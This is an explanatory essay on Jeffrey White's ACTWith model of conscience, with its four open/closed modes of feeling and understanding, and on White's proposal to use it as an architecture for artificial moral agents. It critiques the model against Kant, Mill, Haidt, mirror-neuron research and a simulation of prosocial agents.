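# Jeffrey White's ACTWith model of conscience and its use as a basis for artificial moral agents

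## The problem White set out to solve, and the account of conscience behind the model

The ACTWith model describes conscience as a repeating cycle in which an agent feels out a situation, revises its understanding of it, and acts. The name is short for "As-if Coming-to-Terms-With". "As-if" stands for feeling a situation out, and "coming to terms with" stands for defining it through what one has felt. The model belongs partly to machine ethics, which studies whether and how machines could behave morally, and partly to moral philosophy's older aim of helping people live better.

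Jeffrey White, who developed the ACTWith model, is a philosopher who also trained in chemistry. He received his doctorate from the University of Missouri in 2006. His CV lists a post at KAIST, a technical university in South Korea, from 2010, and later posts in the Netherlands, Portugal and Japan.

White's dissertation was titled *Conscience: toward the mechanism of morality*. The acronym already appears in *Conscience* (2008), a short paper for the World Congress of Philosophy in Seoul, which names Socratic philosophy, neurology and artificial intelligence as the model's inspirations. *Understanding and Augmenting Human Morality* (2010), a chapter in a Springer volume, states the model compactly. It was followed by a much longer chapter, *A General Theory of Moral Agency Grounding Computational Implementations*, also titled "Manufacturing Morality", which White dates to 2012 and PhilArchive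 to 2013. *Models of Moral Cognition* (2013, in print 2014) discusses what a model of morality is for. A book manuscript, *Conscience, the mechanism of morality*, underlies all of these works and uses Socrates as its example of a conscientious life. In 2010 White expected to publish it that year, but more than a decade later he still listed it as a draft under revision.

In the 2010 chapter, White offers the model to people as a tool for refining their own moral lives, and to engineers as the minimum architecture for an artificial moral agent, meaning a machine that acts morally on its own account and does not merely happen to have moral effects. He thinks one structure can serve both purposes because people would accept a machine as moral only if it acted and reacted as they expect a moral human being to. He therefore took the few fixed points of the design from human cognition. Anyone testing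 such a machine may also learn something about people, because they have only human experience to test it against.

The model has had some practical use for the first purpose. White (2025), in *Augmenting Morality through Ethics Education*, reports teaching with it in technology ethics courses in the Netherlands and South Korea. As a design for machines, the model is a conceptual proposal, and White's papers from 2010 to 2013 contain no experiments, programs or equations.

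### Moral theories as something to program

When White was developing the model, many designers hoped to build a moral machine by programming it with a rule from a moral theory. Most of these rules came from two traditions. Immanuel Kant held that one should act only on principles that one could will everyone to follow. Utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill held that the best action is the one that produces the most happiness overall.

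Designers also had to decide how much of a moral agent they wanted. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, drew up the classification that White starts from, in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), and again in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009):

- An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have moral consequences, intended or not. A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time qualifies. So do the robotic camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of child riders.
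- An implicit ethical agent has moral considerations in its design, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples are cockpit alarms and cash machines that must pay out the right sum. A computer that a virus has turned into a sender of spam is the unethical counterpart.
- An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict.
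- A full ethical agent has, in addition, the features that people usually attribute to one another: consciousness, free will and intentionality (having thoughts that are about something). Normal adult humans are the prime example.

Moor advised designers to aim for explicit agents, because full agents were too ambitious a target for the time being and implicit agents too modest. He also proposed a test by which observers could credit a robot with competence in an area if it could justify its decisions there as persuasively as good human decision-makers justify theirs. The classification is still in use; Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses it against the European Union's AI Act.

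White aims for the full agent, and he objects to Moor that nobody has yet described human moral agency in terms that apply to a computer. Without such a description, humans and computers cannot be ranked on the same ladder, and some humans might turn out to stand on the third rung, or even the second. White also asks where the robot's reasons would come from. Moor's partial answer is that a chess program plays well without consciousness because it receives the right information and processes it well, and that ethics in a limited area might work the same way. If so, engineers can get a long way without the theory White is asking for. His demand for it is a serious objection only to someone who hopes to build or recognise a full agent.

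*Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000), which White quotes at length, had already directly examined whether a computer could run a moral theory. Colin Allen wrote it with Gary Varner and Jason Zinser. In an interview in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (Allen, 2010), he recalls coming to the subject as a philosopher of science and mind who had mostly studied animal cognition. He asked Varner, an ethicist colleague, to write with him, and began with the technical question of whether theories such as Kant's or Bentham's were computable.

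The passages White quotes present utilitarianism as impractical for machines, and Allen, Varner and Zinser call it "a computational black hole". To maximise happiness, a machine must assign a number to each possible action's effect on every member of the moral community. Each effect has further effects, these interact, and the machine must finish the calculation in time to act. If the effects go on for ever, the calculation may never end. Even if the machine avoided this problem, it would need a scientific theory good enough to predict the distant future.

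Theories of duty avoid the endless calculation, but duties can conflict. Allen, Varner and Zinser count this as a major problem for most such theories, with Kant's as a possible exception. A utilitarian only requires the robot to behave rightly, however it does so. But calling an agent good in Kant's sense implies something about how it deliberates, so the designer would have to reproduce that deliberation. Kant also appears to hold that a moral agent must try to be good and so must be able to fail. Allen, Varner and Zinser are willing to accept that a machine unable to do wrong might therefore fall short of true moral agency. They suggest that it may be acceptable to program a computer so that it cannot fail, though not to attempt the same with a child.

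White is unwilling to set out to make a moral agent and settle for something else, which he compares to baking an omelette in place of a cake. He adds that an agent unable to make a moral mistake could hardly judge the morality of anyone's actions, including its own, because judging draws on the ability to imagine having acted otherwise. This second argument is weaker than the first. A chess program that never blundered could still spot an opponent's blunder by working through moves it would never play itself. White needs a further reason to think that moral judgment differs from chess in this respect, and the most likely one is his view that moral judgment starts from feeling.

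### Architecture before rules

White's alternative, proposed in the 2010 chapter, is to reverse the order of work and "first specify the necessary architecture", then see what moral framework arises when it runs properly. His case rests mostly on reasons why imported rules fail, which he gives in the general-theory chapter.

Any list of principles, however systematic, will eventually produce a conflict in a complicated enough environment. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are the standard example. The first forbids a robot to harm a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Moor observes that a robot strictly following this law might have to leave its owner and roam the world preventing injuries. When no principle fits a situation, a person can still act on a little experience, while a machine with nothing but rules will apply the wrong one or do nothing.

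White's deeper complaint is about where the rules come from. People arrived at their principles by learning from their mistakes, and they continue to revise them. A designer who copies those principles into a machine with a different body and no such history has built "a very complicated thermostat". To be a moral agent, the machine must produce its own principles, or at least be able to test and change the ones it receives. White also thinks designers copied the wrong thing, because the textbook versions of Kant and Mill leave out conscience, which he considers central to both.

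*Models of Moral Cognition* also draws on an argument by the philosopher Stephen Stich, who suspected that people do not store moral knowledge as definitions with necessary and sufficient conditions. They may store it as examples and stories, which would explain why moral teachers have preferred parables to principles. If Stich is right, rules summarize moral knowledge that people already have, so they are a poor starting point for building a moral agent. White does not conclude that reasoning is dispensable, however, and he complains that some psychologists have gone too far in that direction.

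These arguments count much more against a machine that has fixed rules and cannot learn than against one that starts from given rules and has a good procedure for revising them. White's own condition allows the second kind. Designers commonly distinguish top-down systems, which start from explicit rules, bottom-up systems, which learn from experience, and hybrids. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* still sorts machine ethics this way. White recommends a compromise, a hybrid that is closer to bottom-up. It can accept principles from outside, and it confirms, refines or generates principles through its own experience.

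The standing worry about learning systems, as Allen, Varner and Zinser warned, is that they make mistakes and nobody can see inside them. White replies that these mistakes have been failures to give the output the laboratory expected, not moral mistakes. In a moral setting, departing from what others expect may even be right, as it is for a conscientious objector. That is true of some departures, but a designer whose machine disobeys needs to know whether it is following its conscience or malfunctioning, and White gives no test for this.

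The layout of White's hybrid comes from CLARION, a computer model of human learning by the cognitive scientist Ron Sun. CLARION has an implicit level, where skills build up through practice without the learner being able to state them, and an explicit level of rules and concepts that a person could put into words. Learning can run upward, so that rules form out of practice. White keeps the two levels and the upward direction, but his lower level is affective, a matter of feeling, and his upper level is rational. He leaves Sun's learning procedures behind. White describes ACTWith as a model of how an agent controls the flow of information, with no commitment to a particular task or kind of hardware. (Despite the name, it has no deliberate connection with ACT-R, another well-known cognitive architecture.)

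The change at the lower level matters because implicit knowledge can involve hardly any feeling, as when a typist knows where the keys are. So a model of how rules grow out of practice does not by itself show that moral rules grow out of feeling. White supplies that connection with his account of conscience.

### Conscience as the joining of situations

Most people think of conscience as a voice that warns against doing wrong. White accepts this and asks what it would take for the warning to come at the right moment. To object to one plan and not another, conscience must have access to every process by which the agent forms plans and foresees their results. White concludes that conscience steers the whole agent, and that the voice is only the part of its work that people notice. The claim that conscience monitors plans is persuasive, since something has to monitor them if the warning is to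 arrive before the act. But it does not follow that conscience steers the agent, because something can monitor all of an agent's plans without controlling what the agent does.

White explains the steering through the parts of the word "conscience". "Con-" means together. "Science" usually names a field such as chemistry, but White points out that there is no chemistry without a chemist in the middle of it. Removing the particular subject matter leaves the general condition of finding oneself among things and having to act there. White calls this a situation, meaning the agent and environment together, as the agent experiences them. Con-science is then the joining of situations. The agent compares its present situation with another, which it may remember, foresee or find someone else living through, and learns how the two differ and which is better.

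White reads "consciousness" in a parallel way, drawing on William James. In *The Principles of Psychology*, James used "sciousness" for a stream of sensation that he found at the limits of introspection. White holds that consciousness joins merely felt moments into distinct experiences, while conscience joins whole situations.

The wordplay illustrates this view but does not prove it. The Latin *scientia* means knowledge, with no sense of place, and *conscientia* meant roughly knowledge shared with someone else or with oneself. "Consciousness" comes from the same Latin source, so the contrast between the two roots is White's own. Even a flawless etymology would show only how people once used a word. White still needs a reason to believe that agents really compare situations and act on the result, and he looks for it in biology.

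Homeostasis is how a living body keeps its internal conditions steady, for example by sweating or shivering to hold its temperature. White describes conscience as an extension of this process. An organism that can tell better situations from worse will seek those that feel good and avoid those that feel bad. The choice matters to the organism because it must then keep its balance in whatever situation it reaches. Human beings have to do this among other people, and each has to remain a coherent person as the surroundings change. On White's account, conscience maintains that coherence, much as simpler mechanisms keep the body's internal conditions steady.

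This partly resolves an old puzzle that White mentions, which is that tradition makes conscience responsible for both self-preservation and selflessness. If the environment includes other people, staying in balance with it may require some of each. But homeostasis most easily explains why an agent would care about its own situation. A body can stay in balance while ignoring a stranger in trouble, so the agent must first take in the stranger's situation for the stranger to matter to it.

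White illustrates this letting in with a clam, which opens to water carrying food and gases, closes, and expels its waste. Over time it builds up flesh, a shell and perhaps a pearl. A person similarly opens to information, then closes and works with what they already have. This builds up experience, which guides later openings and closings and may eventually amount to practical wisdom. White calls both processes respiration and concludes that the designer of a moral machine "must give it breath". In the preface to the book manuscript, White contrasts this with a rock, which heats and cools with its surroundings and, he says, cannot open to some things and close to others.

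The comparison is loose. White himself points out that a clam must feed on whatever the tide brings, while more complex organisms can seek out some situations and avoid others. The whole model depends on a second difference, which is that a clam's shell is simply open or shut, while White's human agent can be open or closed in feeling and in understanding separately. The four possible combinations are the model's four modes.

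## A passer-by and a sick man: how the four-step cycle works

White names each of the four modes with two letters, "o" for open and "c" for closed. The first letter gives the setting of feeling ("as-if") and the second the setting of understanding ("coming to terms"):

- o/c: the agent feels a situation out, but interprets it with the ideas it already has.
- o/o: the agent goes on feeling, and also lets the situation change its ideas.
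- c/o: the agent stops taking in new feeling and works out what the experience means.
- c/c: the agent acts on what it now holds, or reflects on it.

The modes repeat in this order, and only one setting changes at each step. First feeling opens, then understanding opens, then feeling closes, and finally understanding closes. Understanding is therefore always one step behind feeling, which fits White's view that morality grows from feeling. White calls the cycle "the beating heart of conscience", partly because tradition places conscience in the heart and partly because a heart, like the cycle, takes in and sends out.

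### The passer-by who opens

In White's main illustration, a man walking down an icy city street comes upon a sick man sitting over a steaming manhole cover. The steam is his only source of heat, but it soaks his rags and freezes in his beard. He has sores on his lips, and his bloody feet hang in the slush. The passer-by can open or close to him.

Suppose the passer-by opens, perhaps after overcoming some disgust. In o/c, he draws on his own past to feel what it must be like to sit there. White adds in the general-theory chapter that the passer-by looks for signs of how the sick man feels and fills any gaps from his own experience. He already sympathizes, but he could easily be wrong about what the man is going through.

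In o/o, the passer-by uses the sick man's perspective to correct his own. He might ask the man about his situation, or study his expressions and movements. White calls this the mode of concern. For example, if the passer-by had assumed that the man wanted a bed in a shelter, he would drop that assumption once the man explained why he stays away from shelters.

In c/o, the passer-by stops gathering impressions and lets the man's situation sink in as if it were his own. He compares it with his actual situation and feels the difference. White describes this as being "moved" in compassion and treats the felt difference as the motive for action. In c/c, the passer-by acts, perhaps by giving the man some money, and carries the experience into the next situation. Or he reflects and opens again, looking for a better understanding.

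The example is a good argument for including both feeling and understanding. If the passer-by only felt, he would respond to the sick man as he imagined him, while understanding without feeling would leave him informed but unmoved. It is less clear why the cycle leads to charity. White allows that the comparison may teach the passer-by to count his blessings, so he could complete every step correctly and then go home grateful, without helping.

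It is also somewhat unclear when the agent's own experience enters the cycle. In *Models of Moral Cognition*, White applies the same cycle to Socrates. Because Socrates professed to know nothing, he opens first to other people's situation and then to their way of understanding it, and his own experience becomes active only at c/o. The passer-by uses his own experience from the start. This seems more realistic, because it is hard to imagine being cold without any memory of cold, but the Socratic version may work better as advice against judging too early.

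### The passer-by who closes

The passer-by may instead close to the man in disgust and walk on. He opens to his own past or future situations. In White's example, he relives a trip to Disney World or imagines a meal with his mistress. The cycle runs as usual, but only over his own life. White therefore holds that nobody is literally "without a conscience". People described this way fail to use certain modes when morality calls for them.

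White's literary example is Dickens's Scrooge, who ignores suffering children because he reasons that the world already has too many people. He leaves their situations out of his deliberations, so he feels no obligation to them. White thinks that closing in this way benefits the agent, especially in an economy that rewards selfishness. The open agent, by contrast, becomes increasingly burdened as other people fall into need.

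Running the cycle therefore does not make an agent moral. A burglar could feel out his next job, revise his plans, absorb the lesson and act without considering the householder. The two passers-by differ morally in whose situations they are open to.

White also describes the personality that would result from habitually using one mode and neglecting the rest. He admits that such people are unrealistic but finds the types easy to recognize. The o/c person is warm but "flaky", and truly sympathizes with others but can't learn from it. The c/o person is cold and inquiring, and wants to know how someone got into trouble and how they plan to get out, without feeling any of it. In the general-theory chapter, White imagines both as policemen. The warm one lets people go if they meant no harm, while the cold one dutifully records their testimony and applies the law anyway. The o/o person is a saint,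 a rare type whose habits many religions try to cultivate. The c/c person is selfish and arrogant, and White identifies this mode with the psychopath.

White's later work suggests that his portrait of the psychopath is too simple. In the abstract of *An information processing model of psychopathy and anti-social personality disorders* (2012), he calls psychopathy a complex family of disorders and notes that the brain regions involved serve planning and learning as well as emotion. A manipulative psychopath also needs to know how other people think, which looks more like c/o than c/c. White describes both types as cold and calculating, so he never clearly separated them.

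A bigger difficulty is that the kind passer-by is also in c/c when he hands over his money. Everyone has to close in order to act, so a saint who always stayed in o/o would never help anybody. White answers that the difference lies in habit and choice of target. The psychopath is routinely closed to other people, while the kind passer-by closes after he has opened. The same person may also be o/o toward his own possible futures and c/c toward everyone else's. In *Models of Moral Cognition*, White treats a habit as an allocation of resources, such as how much time an agent spends in each mode.

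This is a reasonable answer, but it means that an observer can learn little about an agent's character from the letters alone. The observer would also need to know toward whom the agent is closed, how often, and what came before.

### Disgust and mirroring

White derives the closed setting from disgust and the open setting from mirroring, the capacity to reproduce in oneself what another person is feeling or doing. To support the role of disgust, White cites research in which easily disgusted people made harsher moral judgments, and experimenters temporarily produced the same effect with disgusting and irritating noises. Both results are roughly what one would expect if disgust makes people shut others out.

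White uses "closed" to mean both keeping information out and working on information that is already in, and disgust explains only the first meaning. The second appears when he writes that open processes let information in and closed ones process it. When the kind passer-by reaches c/o, he closes his feeling to digest what he has felt, and compassion moves him at this point, though nothing has disgusted him. A clam uses one shell for both purposes, which may be why a single word seemed enough. But the difference matters to the sick man, because a passer-by who is closed in the first sense ignores him, while one who is closed in the second is thinking about him. A reader can usually tell from the context which is meant, but a program would need separate controls.

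The case for mirroring rests on mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal performs an action and when it observes the same action. Researchers first described them in monkeys and then proposed a similar system in humans. In 2000, the neuroscientist Vilayanur Ramachandran predicted that mirror neurons would do for psychology what DNA had done for biology, according to the British Psychological Society. Nearly twenty years later, a team led by Soukayna Bekkali and Peter Enticott reviewed 52 papers on whether mirror activity in people is associated with empathy. The Society described the evidence that mirror neurons provide the basis for empathy as "not a lot".

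Other evidence is mixed. *What Else Is Happening to the Mirror Neurons?*, a survey of research from 1996 to 2024, is fairly favourable, and notes that seeing others in pain or joy produces brain activity that overlaps with that of first-hand experience. *The body in language, the language beyond the body* describes a brain-imaging study that looked for areas active both when people performed an action and when they heard someone else perform it. People with stronger responses in these areas also scored higher on an empathy questionnaire. Differences in these responses explained about 40% of the variation in scores, which the article calls "only a partial link".

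A correlation of that size is substantial for this kind of research, but it does not show that mirroring causes empathy, and answering a questionnaire is quite different from stopping to help a stranger. The link may also depend on what people are watching. *Empathic Dimensions Influence Motor Resonance Magnitude During Transitive but Not Intransitive Action* reports a relation between empathy and the observer's motor response for actions directed at an object, and none for other actions.

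The same study divides empathy into an affective part, sharing another person's emotion, and a cognitive part, understanding their state of mind, and associates the two with different sets of brain regions. This supports the model better than mirror neurons do, because White needs feeling and understanding to be separable. The model does not require any particular kind of cell, and White says that designers could take the underlying machinery from brains or from computing. If mirror neurons turned out to matter little for empathy, White could keep the cycle, but he would have less reason to call its open setting a finding from neurology.

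### The warning voice

The familiar voice of conscience comes at c/c, just before action. White explains the timing with the image of a mollusc riding on an emotional inchworm. He offers it in place of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's image of reason as a small rider on the elephant of emotion, which he says does not show how reason and emotion work together. The inchworm reaches its front end toward a possible situation while its tail holds on to the present one. The mollusc opens to what the inchworm has felt and comes to terms with it. Just before the inchworm lifts its tail, the agent has both situations in view, and the voice may stop the agent at this point.

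White's example is Socrates, who refused to take part in the arrest of Leon of Salamis. Socrates said he had a "daemon", an inner sign that held him back from doing wrong. According to White, this inner voice is a rejection of the person one would become through the act, rather than of the act itself or its result. This accounts well for how people talk about integrity, as when they say they could not live with themselves afterwards.

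It seems to leave out Leon, however. The obvious reason not to help with the arrest is what would happen to Leon, and a Socrates who cared only about his own character would be less admirable. White could reply, consistently with the model, that Leon's situation enters earlier in the cycle, while Socrates is still open, and that the voice judges everything he has taken in. But then Leon's fate must be part of what makes the future self repugnant, and White's description of the veto should include it.

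### Other theories in White's notation

White applies the notation to a passage from Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* about how an onlooker comes to share a sufferer's pain. He labels the same words differently in the general-theory chapter and in *Models of Moral Cognition*.

| Smith's description, in paraphrase | General-theory chapter | *Models of Moral Cognition* |
|---|---|---|
| We imagine ourselves in his place | o/c | o/c |
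| We suppose that we suffer as he does | o/o | o/o |
| We enter his body, so to speak | c/o | o/o |
| We become partly the same person | c/c | o/o |
| We form an idea of what he senses | o/c | c/o |
| We feel a weaker version of it | o/o | c/o |
| His pain comes home to us | c/o | c/o |
| We make it our own | c/c | c/c |
| It affects us, and we shudder | o/c | o/c, then c/c in reflection |

In the general-theory chapter, White labels the passage as two full cycles and a return to o/c. In his other version, he labels it as roughly one cycle. Four of the nine phrases have different labels in the two versions, and two of those have opposite labels. For example, becoming partly the same person as the sufferer is closed in both respects in one version and open in both in the other. A cycle can contain smaller cycles, and Smith did not write with these modes in mind. But if White can label the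 passage in two incompatible ways without explaining the change, other readers have little chance of agreeing on how to label a real episode of thought.

White then applies the notation to two recent accounts of moral thinking. The philosopher Paul Thagard's "informed intuition" is a four-step procedure for making decisions. Haidt's social intuitionist model describes how moral judgments arise and spread. Its central claim is that quick intuitions cause the judgments and that people mostly reason afterwards to defend them.

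| Mode | Thagard's procedure | Haidt's model |
|---|---|---|
| o/c | Set out the goals and the possible actions | A gut judgment appears |
| o/o | Reflect on how much each goal matters | No equivalent |
| c/o | Check beliefs about which actions serve which goals | Look for arguments to support the judgment |
| c/c | Judge intuitively, watching one's emotions, and consult others | Give others reasons, which may change their intuitions |

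Haidt's remaining link is the direct influence of other people's judgments, as when someone adopts a view simply because their friends hold it. White finds all four modes in this link.

Some of these matches are forced. White labels listing goals and possible actions as open feeling and closed understanding, although it is mostly analysis. He labels Thagard's last step c/c, although it involves monitoring one's emotional reactions and checking the decision with others, which are open activities in any ordinary sense.

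Haidt's column has a gap because, on White's reading, Haidt moves straight from a gut reaction to a search for supporting arguments, and skips the step at which contact with another situation could produce new ideas. The reasoning that follows can only confirm what the person already felt, which leaves little room for moral growth. Haidt holds that people rarely use reasoning to question their own beliefs, while White thinks they can make a habit of revising them. White's diagram cannot settle how often people do so, which is a question for experiments.

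White draws the stronger conclusion that his model is "more fundamental" because the others map onto it. He adds that he designed it to accommodate such variants, along with psychopaths and artificial agents. But feeling and understanding are each either open or closed, so one of the four labels will fit whatever a mind is doing. Other models could therefore map onto White's even if it were not more fundamental.

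The order of the modes is a more substantial claim, and it could turn out to be false. Someone might work through statistics on homelessness, understand them, and only later feel anything for the people concerned, which would put understanding ahead of feeling. White could accommodate this case by saying that a faint feeling came first, or that a new cycle began halfway through. He treats a step missing from Haidt's model as a defect in that model, and when one of Haidt's links does not fit a single mode, he assigns it all four. To test the order, a researcher would have to decide in advance what counts as open feeling and open understanding, and then see which came first. White does not specify signs of either.

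### What makes an agent open

In the street scene, nearly everything depends on whether the passer-by first opens or closes to the sick man. White describes what follows in each case but gives no rule for which will happen. He comes closest to explaining it through habit, since people who often open to others find it easier to do so again. He calls the resulting cognitive style "conscientiousness". But this habit grows out of earlier openings, so it cannot explain the first one. It also cannot explain a change of heart like that of Dickens's Scrooge, who opens to other people by the end of the story, despite his lifelong habits, after ghosts make him look at their lives and his own.

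In the book manuscript, White writes that people have a limited capacity to open to the world or close off from it, and that "There is no recipe for doing the right thing", because the right thing differs from moment to moment. This is sensible advice for a person, but an agent with limited capacity has to choose where to use it. A passer-by who stops for the sick man may be late for a child waiting outside a school, and he cannot work out which of them should come first from the instruction to be open. White also does not say how much understanding is enough at c/c, the end of the cycle, where the agent may act or go round again to understand better.

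The passer-by feels the difference between the two situations only after he has let the sick man's situation in. That felt difference therefore cannot explain why he lets it in, although White relies on it to explain why agents act.

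## From comparing situations to moral rules: energy, tension and Kant

White explains motives through energy. In the general-theory chapter, he observes that every action leaves an agent in some situation, and the agent must then live there or die. Agents seek situations where they can meet their needs. Some fish, for example, keep to warm water and others to cold. Among the situations that meet their needs, agents prefer those that take the least effort. A good situation is therefore a low-energy one, which meets an agent's needs easily.

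White's everyday example is his television remote control. He keeps it beside him, and feels uncomfortable when he loses it and has to cross the room to change the channel. Before he had used a remote control, he crossed the room every time without discomfort, because he had nothing better to compare it with. In a note, he allows that bodies also tend toward rest through metabolism, without any comparison.

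A low-energy choice can still take hard work. A soldier who climbs a hill in full equipment uses a lot of energy, but he can see more from the top, which makes it easier to hold the field and saves him more energy later. The example leaves the measure of energy rather vague, because calories and a view of the enemy have no common unit and White suggests no way to convert between them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an artificial agent could have almost any goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. White uses this account to reply that agents seek comfortable situations, so their goals are less arbitrary than Bostrom supposes. But which situations an agent finds comfortable depends on its needs, and designers could build a machine that needs paperclips.

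White then extends the measure to other people, writing that it is never good to put another agent in a situation where it cannot live easily. This changes the meaning of "good", since until this point a situation was good for whoever had to live in it. By that earlier measure, a thief who takes a man's coat on a cold night has improved his own situation, and White still has to explain why the other man's loss should matter to the thief.

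### The spring

White pictures conscience as a mechanical spring. An agent rests in situation A until a need arises. It then surveys the available situations, weighs what each would require and what it would give back, and reaches toward a better one, B, while still in A. The tension in the stretched spring is the felt difference between discomfort and comfort, and it moves the agent to B. If the agent leaves something important out of the comparison, it may move to the wrong situation.

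White calls this tension "intension", and holds that to intend something is to feel the tension between where one is and where one could be. This is narrower than intentionality in the usual sense, which covers any thought about something. In *Models of Moral Cognition*, White considers the objection that his version leaves out thoughts about single objects. He answers that objects matter through the situations they change, as a door key does for someone locked out. This answer works for things people want or fear, but less well for a thought about the far side of the moon, which may involve no such tension.

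The spring pulls a person from a worse situation to a better one, but the passer-by is already better off than the sick man, so comparison alone should keep him where he is. White therefore describes compassion as a "translocation of self-interest". For a moment, the passer-by feels as if he were the one sitting on the manhole cover and wants to get off it, though he can end that feeling in more than one way.

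### A gap of seven units

White gives no formula, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that getting through the night costs the passer-by 2 units of effort and the sick man 9. The passer-by opens to the man and feels a gap of 7. Any of these actions would remove it:

| What the passer-by does | His own effort | The sick man's effort | Gap he feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the man a room as warm as his own | 2 | 2 | 0 |
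| Walks away and thinks about something else | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Stays nearby but stops looking | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Gives up his home and joins the man in the street | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The table leaves out the effort of helping. If finding the room takes 3 units, walking away takes less effort overall, and an agent that only minimised its own effort would learn to walk away.

In *Models of Moral Cognition*, White offers a broader measure by identifying the highest good with the least strain between one's own and others' situations, both now and in the expected future. If this strain counts even when nobody feels it, walking away from the man in the street no longer removes it, but joining him there still does. A measure of differences alone cannot distinguish a city where everyone is warm from one where everyone is freezing.

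The sick man's effort therefore has to matter to the passer-by directly, and must still matter when the passer-by looks away. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested a mechanism of this kind in simulated agents that learn to keep their own energy at a healthy level. Capuchin monkeys that share food through a mesh inspired their simplest experiment, in which one agent controls the food and at each step either eats or passes food to a partner that cannot act. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy.

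The agent rarely passed food when it was concerned only with its own energy. Letting it observe its partner's energy made little difference. It learned to share when Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's "drive", a measure of unmet need, to its own:

total drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

The agent with this coupling passed more food than necessary when it could not observe its partner. If it could also observe the partner, it passed food mainly when the partner needed it.

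In the street example, the same formula gives the passer-by a total of 2 + 0.5 × 9 = 6.5. Finding the man a room reduces this to 3, so helping is worthwhile if the effort adds less than 3.5. Walking away leaves the total at 6.5, and joining the man in the street raises it to 13.5.

This experiment supports White's view that knowing about someone's need is not enough to motivate help. But it counts against the hope that concern for others will emerge from self-regulation alone, because Yoshida and Man built the coupling into the agents. In further experiments, agents learned to infer a partner's condition from its outward expressions, using their own expressions as a guide. Although these agents learned to recognise distress, their designers had decided that it would matter to them. The experiments used very simple worlds, and none of the agents had White's four modes.

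### Conscience in Mill and Kant

White looks for this concern in what Mill and Kant wrote about conscience. Mill called conscience a "mass of feeling" that a person must break through to do wrong, and that returns afterwards as remorse. He also thought people naturally want their feelings and aims to harmonize with those of others. White concludes that Mill made conscience the final judge of action. Mill answered the complaint that nobody has time to calculate consequences by saying that humanity has had its whole past to learn them. White adds that conscience shows when these inherited lessons have failed.

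Mill himself defines conscience more narrowly, as "a pain, more or less intense, attendant on violation of duty" (quoted in La Rocca, 2016). If the pain follows a violation of duty, something else must determine what the duty is, and for Mill this is the general happiness. He therefore supports White on what moves people to act well, but not on what makes an act right.

White thinks that Kant supplies the other half of the picture, harmony within a person. He relies on three of Kant's ideas:

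- Sympathy. Kant writes that people should not avoid the poor and the sick to spare themselves painful feelings. Nature has given people this sympathy as a "spring" that prompts them to duties which reason alone might not accomplish. White identifies the spring with conscience.
- The good will. In the translation White uses, its maxim (the principle it acts on) would not be "repugnant to itself" as a universal law. White takes repugnance to mean disgust, so that a good will avoids becoming a self that disgusts it.
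- Reverence. White describes this as the feeling people have toward a moral exemplar, which leads them to imitate that person and measure themselves against them.

The passage on sympathy helps White most, since Kant says there that the passer-by should not look away. However, Kant presents this as a duty, and the feeling he names is sympathy, not conscience. The argument from repugnance is weak. Kant's German verb, *widerstreiten*, means "to conflict", and "repugnant" has an older sense of "contradictory" that survives in law, as when a statute is repugnant to a constitution. That sense also fits Kant's requirement that a maxim not be repugnant to itself, since a maxim cannot feel disgust.

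### Three rules and how an agent might reach them

Kant called his rule of acting only on universal principles the categorical imperative. White restated it in 2010 in three forms, which he repeated in the general-theory chapter:

- Do not become, through action or inaction, an object of self-disgust.
- Do become, through action or inaction, an object of reverence.
- Do not put anyone else in a situation you would not seek for yourself.

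White considers the rule about situations the simplest, and notes that breaking it may also mean breaking one of the others. But the rule does not mention inaction, so the passer-by, who did not put the sick man on the manhole cover, can walk past without breaking it. The rules about disgust and reverence cover walking past, but they depend on the standards of the agent or his admirers, so a man who is proud of never giving to beggars will not disgust himself by doing it.

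The rule about situations resembles the negative version of the Golden Rule, "do not do to others what you would not want done to you". Kant rejected that version as a substitute for his own principle in a footnote to the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*. He pointed out that a criminal could use it against the judge who sentences him, and that many people would gladly give up others' help if this excused them from helping. Both objections also apply to White's rule.

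White expects an agent to arrive at these rules through experience. The agent meets the sick man, opens to him, and learns from the comparison that his situation is not worth seeking. It may also notice ways of acting worth copying or avoiding. After many varied meetings of this kind, it extracts a general rule from what they have in common. White expects the rule to match his restatements in form, though probably not in wording.

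The obvious lesson for the agent from these meetings is to avoid ending up on a manhole cover itself. To learn not to put others there, it would need to have harmed people and felt the result, which doesn't happen in the street scene. White could add such an episode, for example by having the agent evict a tenant and later meet him in the street. Even then, the agent would need a reason to care about the tenant's situation after it stopped imagining itself in his place.

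### Whether duty is a feeling

White anticipates the objection that, for Kant, duty is a matter of reason. He replies that conscience, the process that produces duty, matters more than the idea of duty. On his reading, the categorical imperative is a theoretical statement of what conscience already does. He cites Kant's remark that "the only duty there is here room for" is to cultivate one's conscience, and concludes that being conscientious is an agent's sole moral duty. But when he repeats the phrase, he drops "here", the word that limits Kant's remark to the subject under discussion.

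Scholars disagree about how much of conscience is feeling in Kant's account. *Kant's Conception of Conscience* notes that some commentators treat conscience as a special kind of moral judgment and others as a kind of feeling, and finds neither approach helpful. *The Judge in the Mirror* (2014) argues that conscience is an inner judge whose verdict triggers feelings. Kahn, in *Kant's Theory of Conscience*, likewise describes an inner court that acquits people or declares them deserving of punishment. Ware (2014) finds that Kant insists both that moral motivation must come from a feeling of reverence, which many translators call respect, and that acting from respect is simply recognising the moral law's authority.

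White is therefore right that a Kant without feeling is incomplete. But on the judicial readings, feeling follows the verdict, while White's agent starts with feeling and reaches the law at the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* describes the categorical imperative as the law of an autonomous will, a will that makes its own law, so reason for Kant does more than serve the passions.

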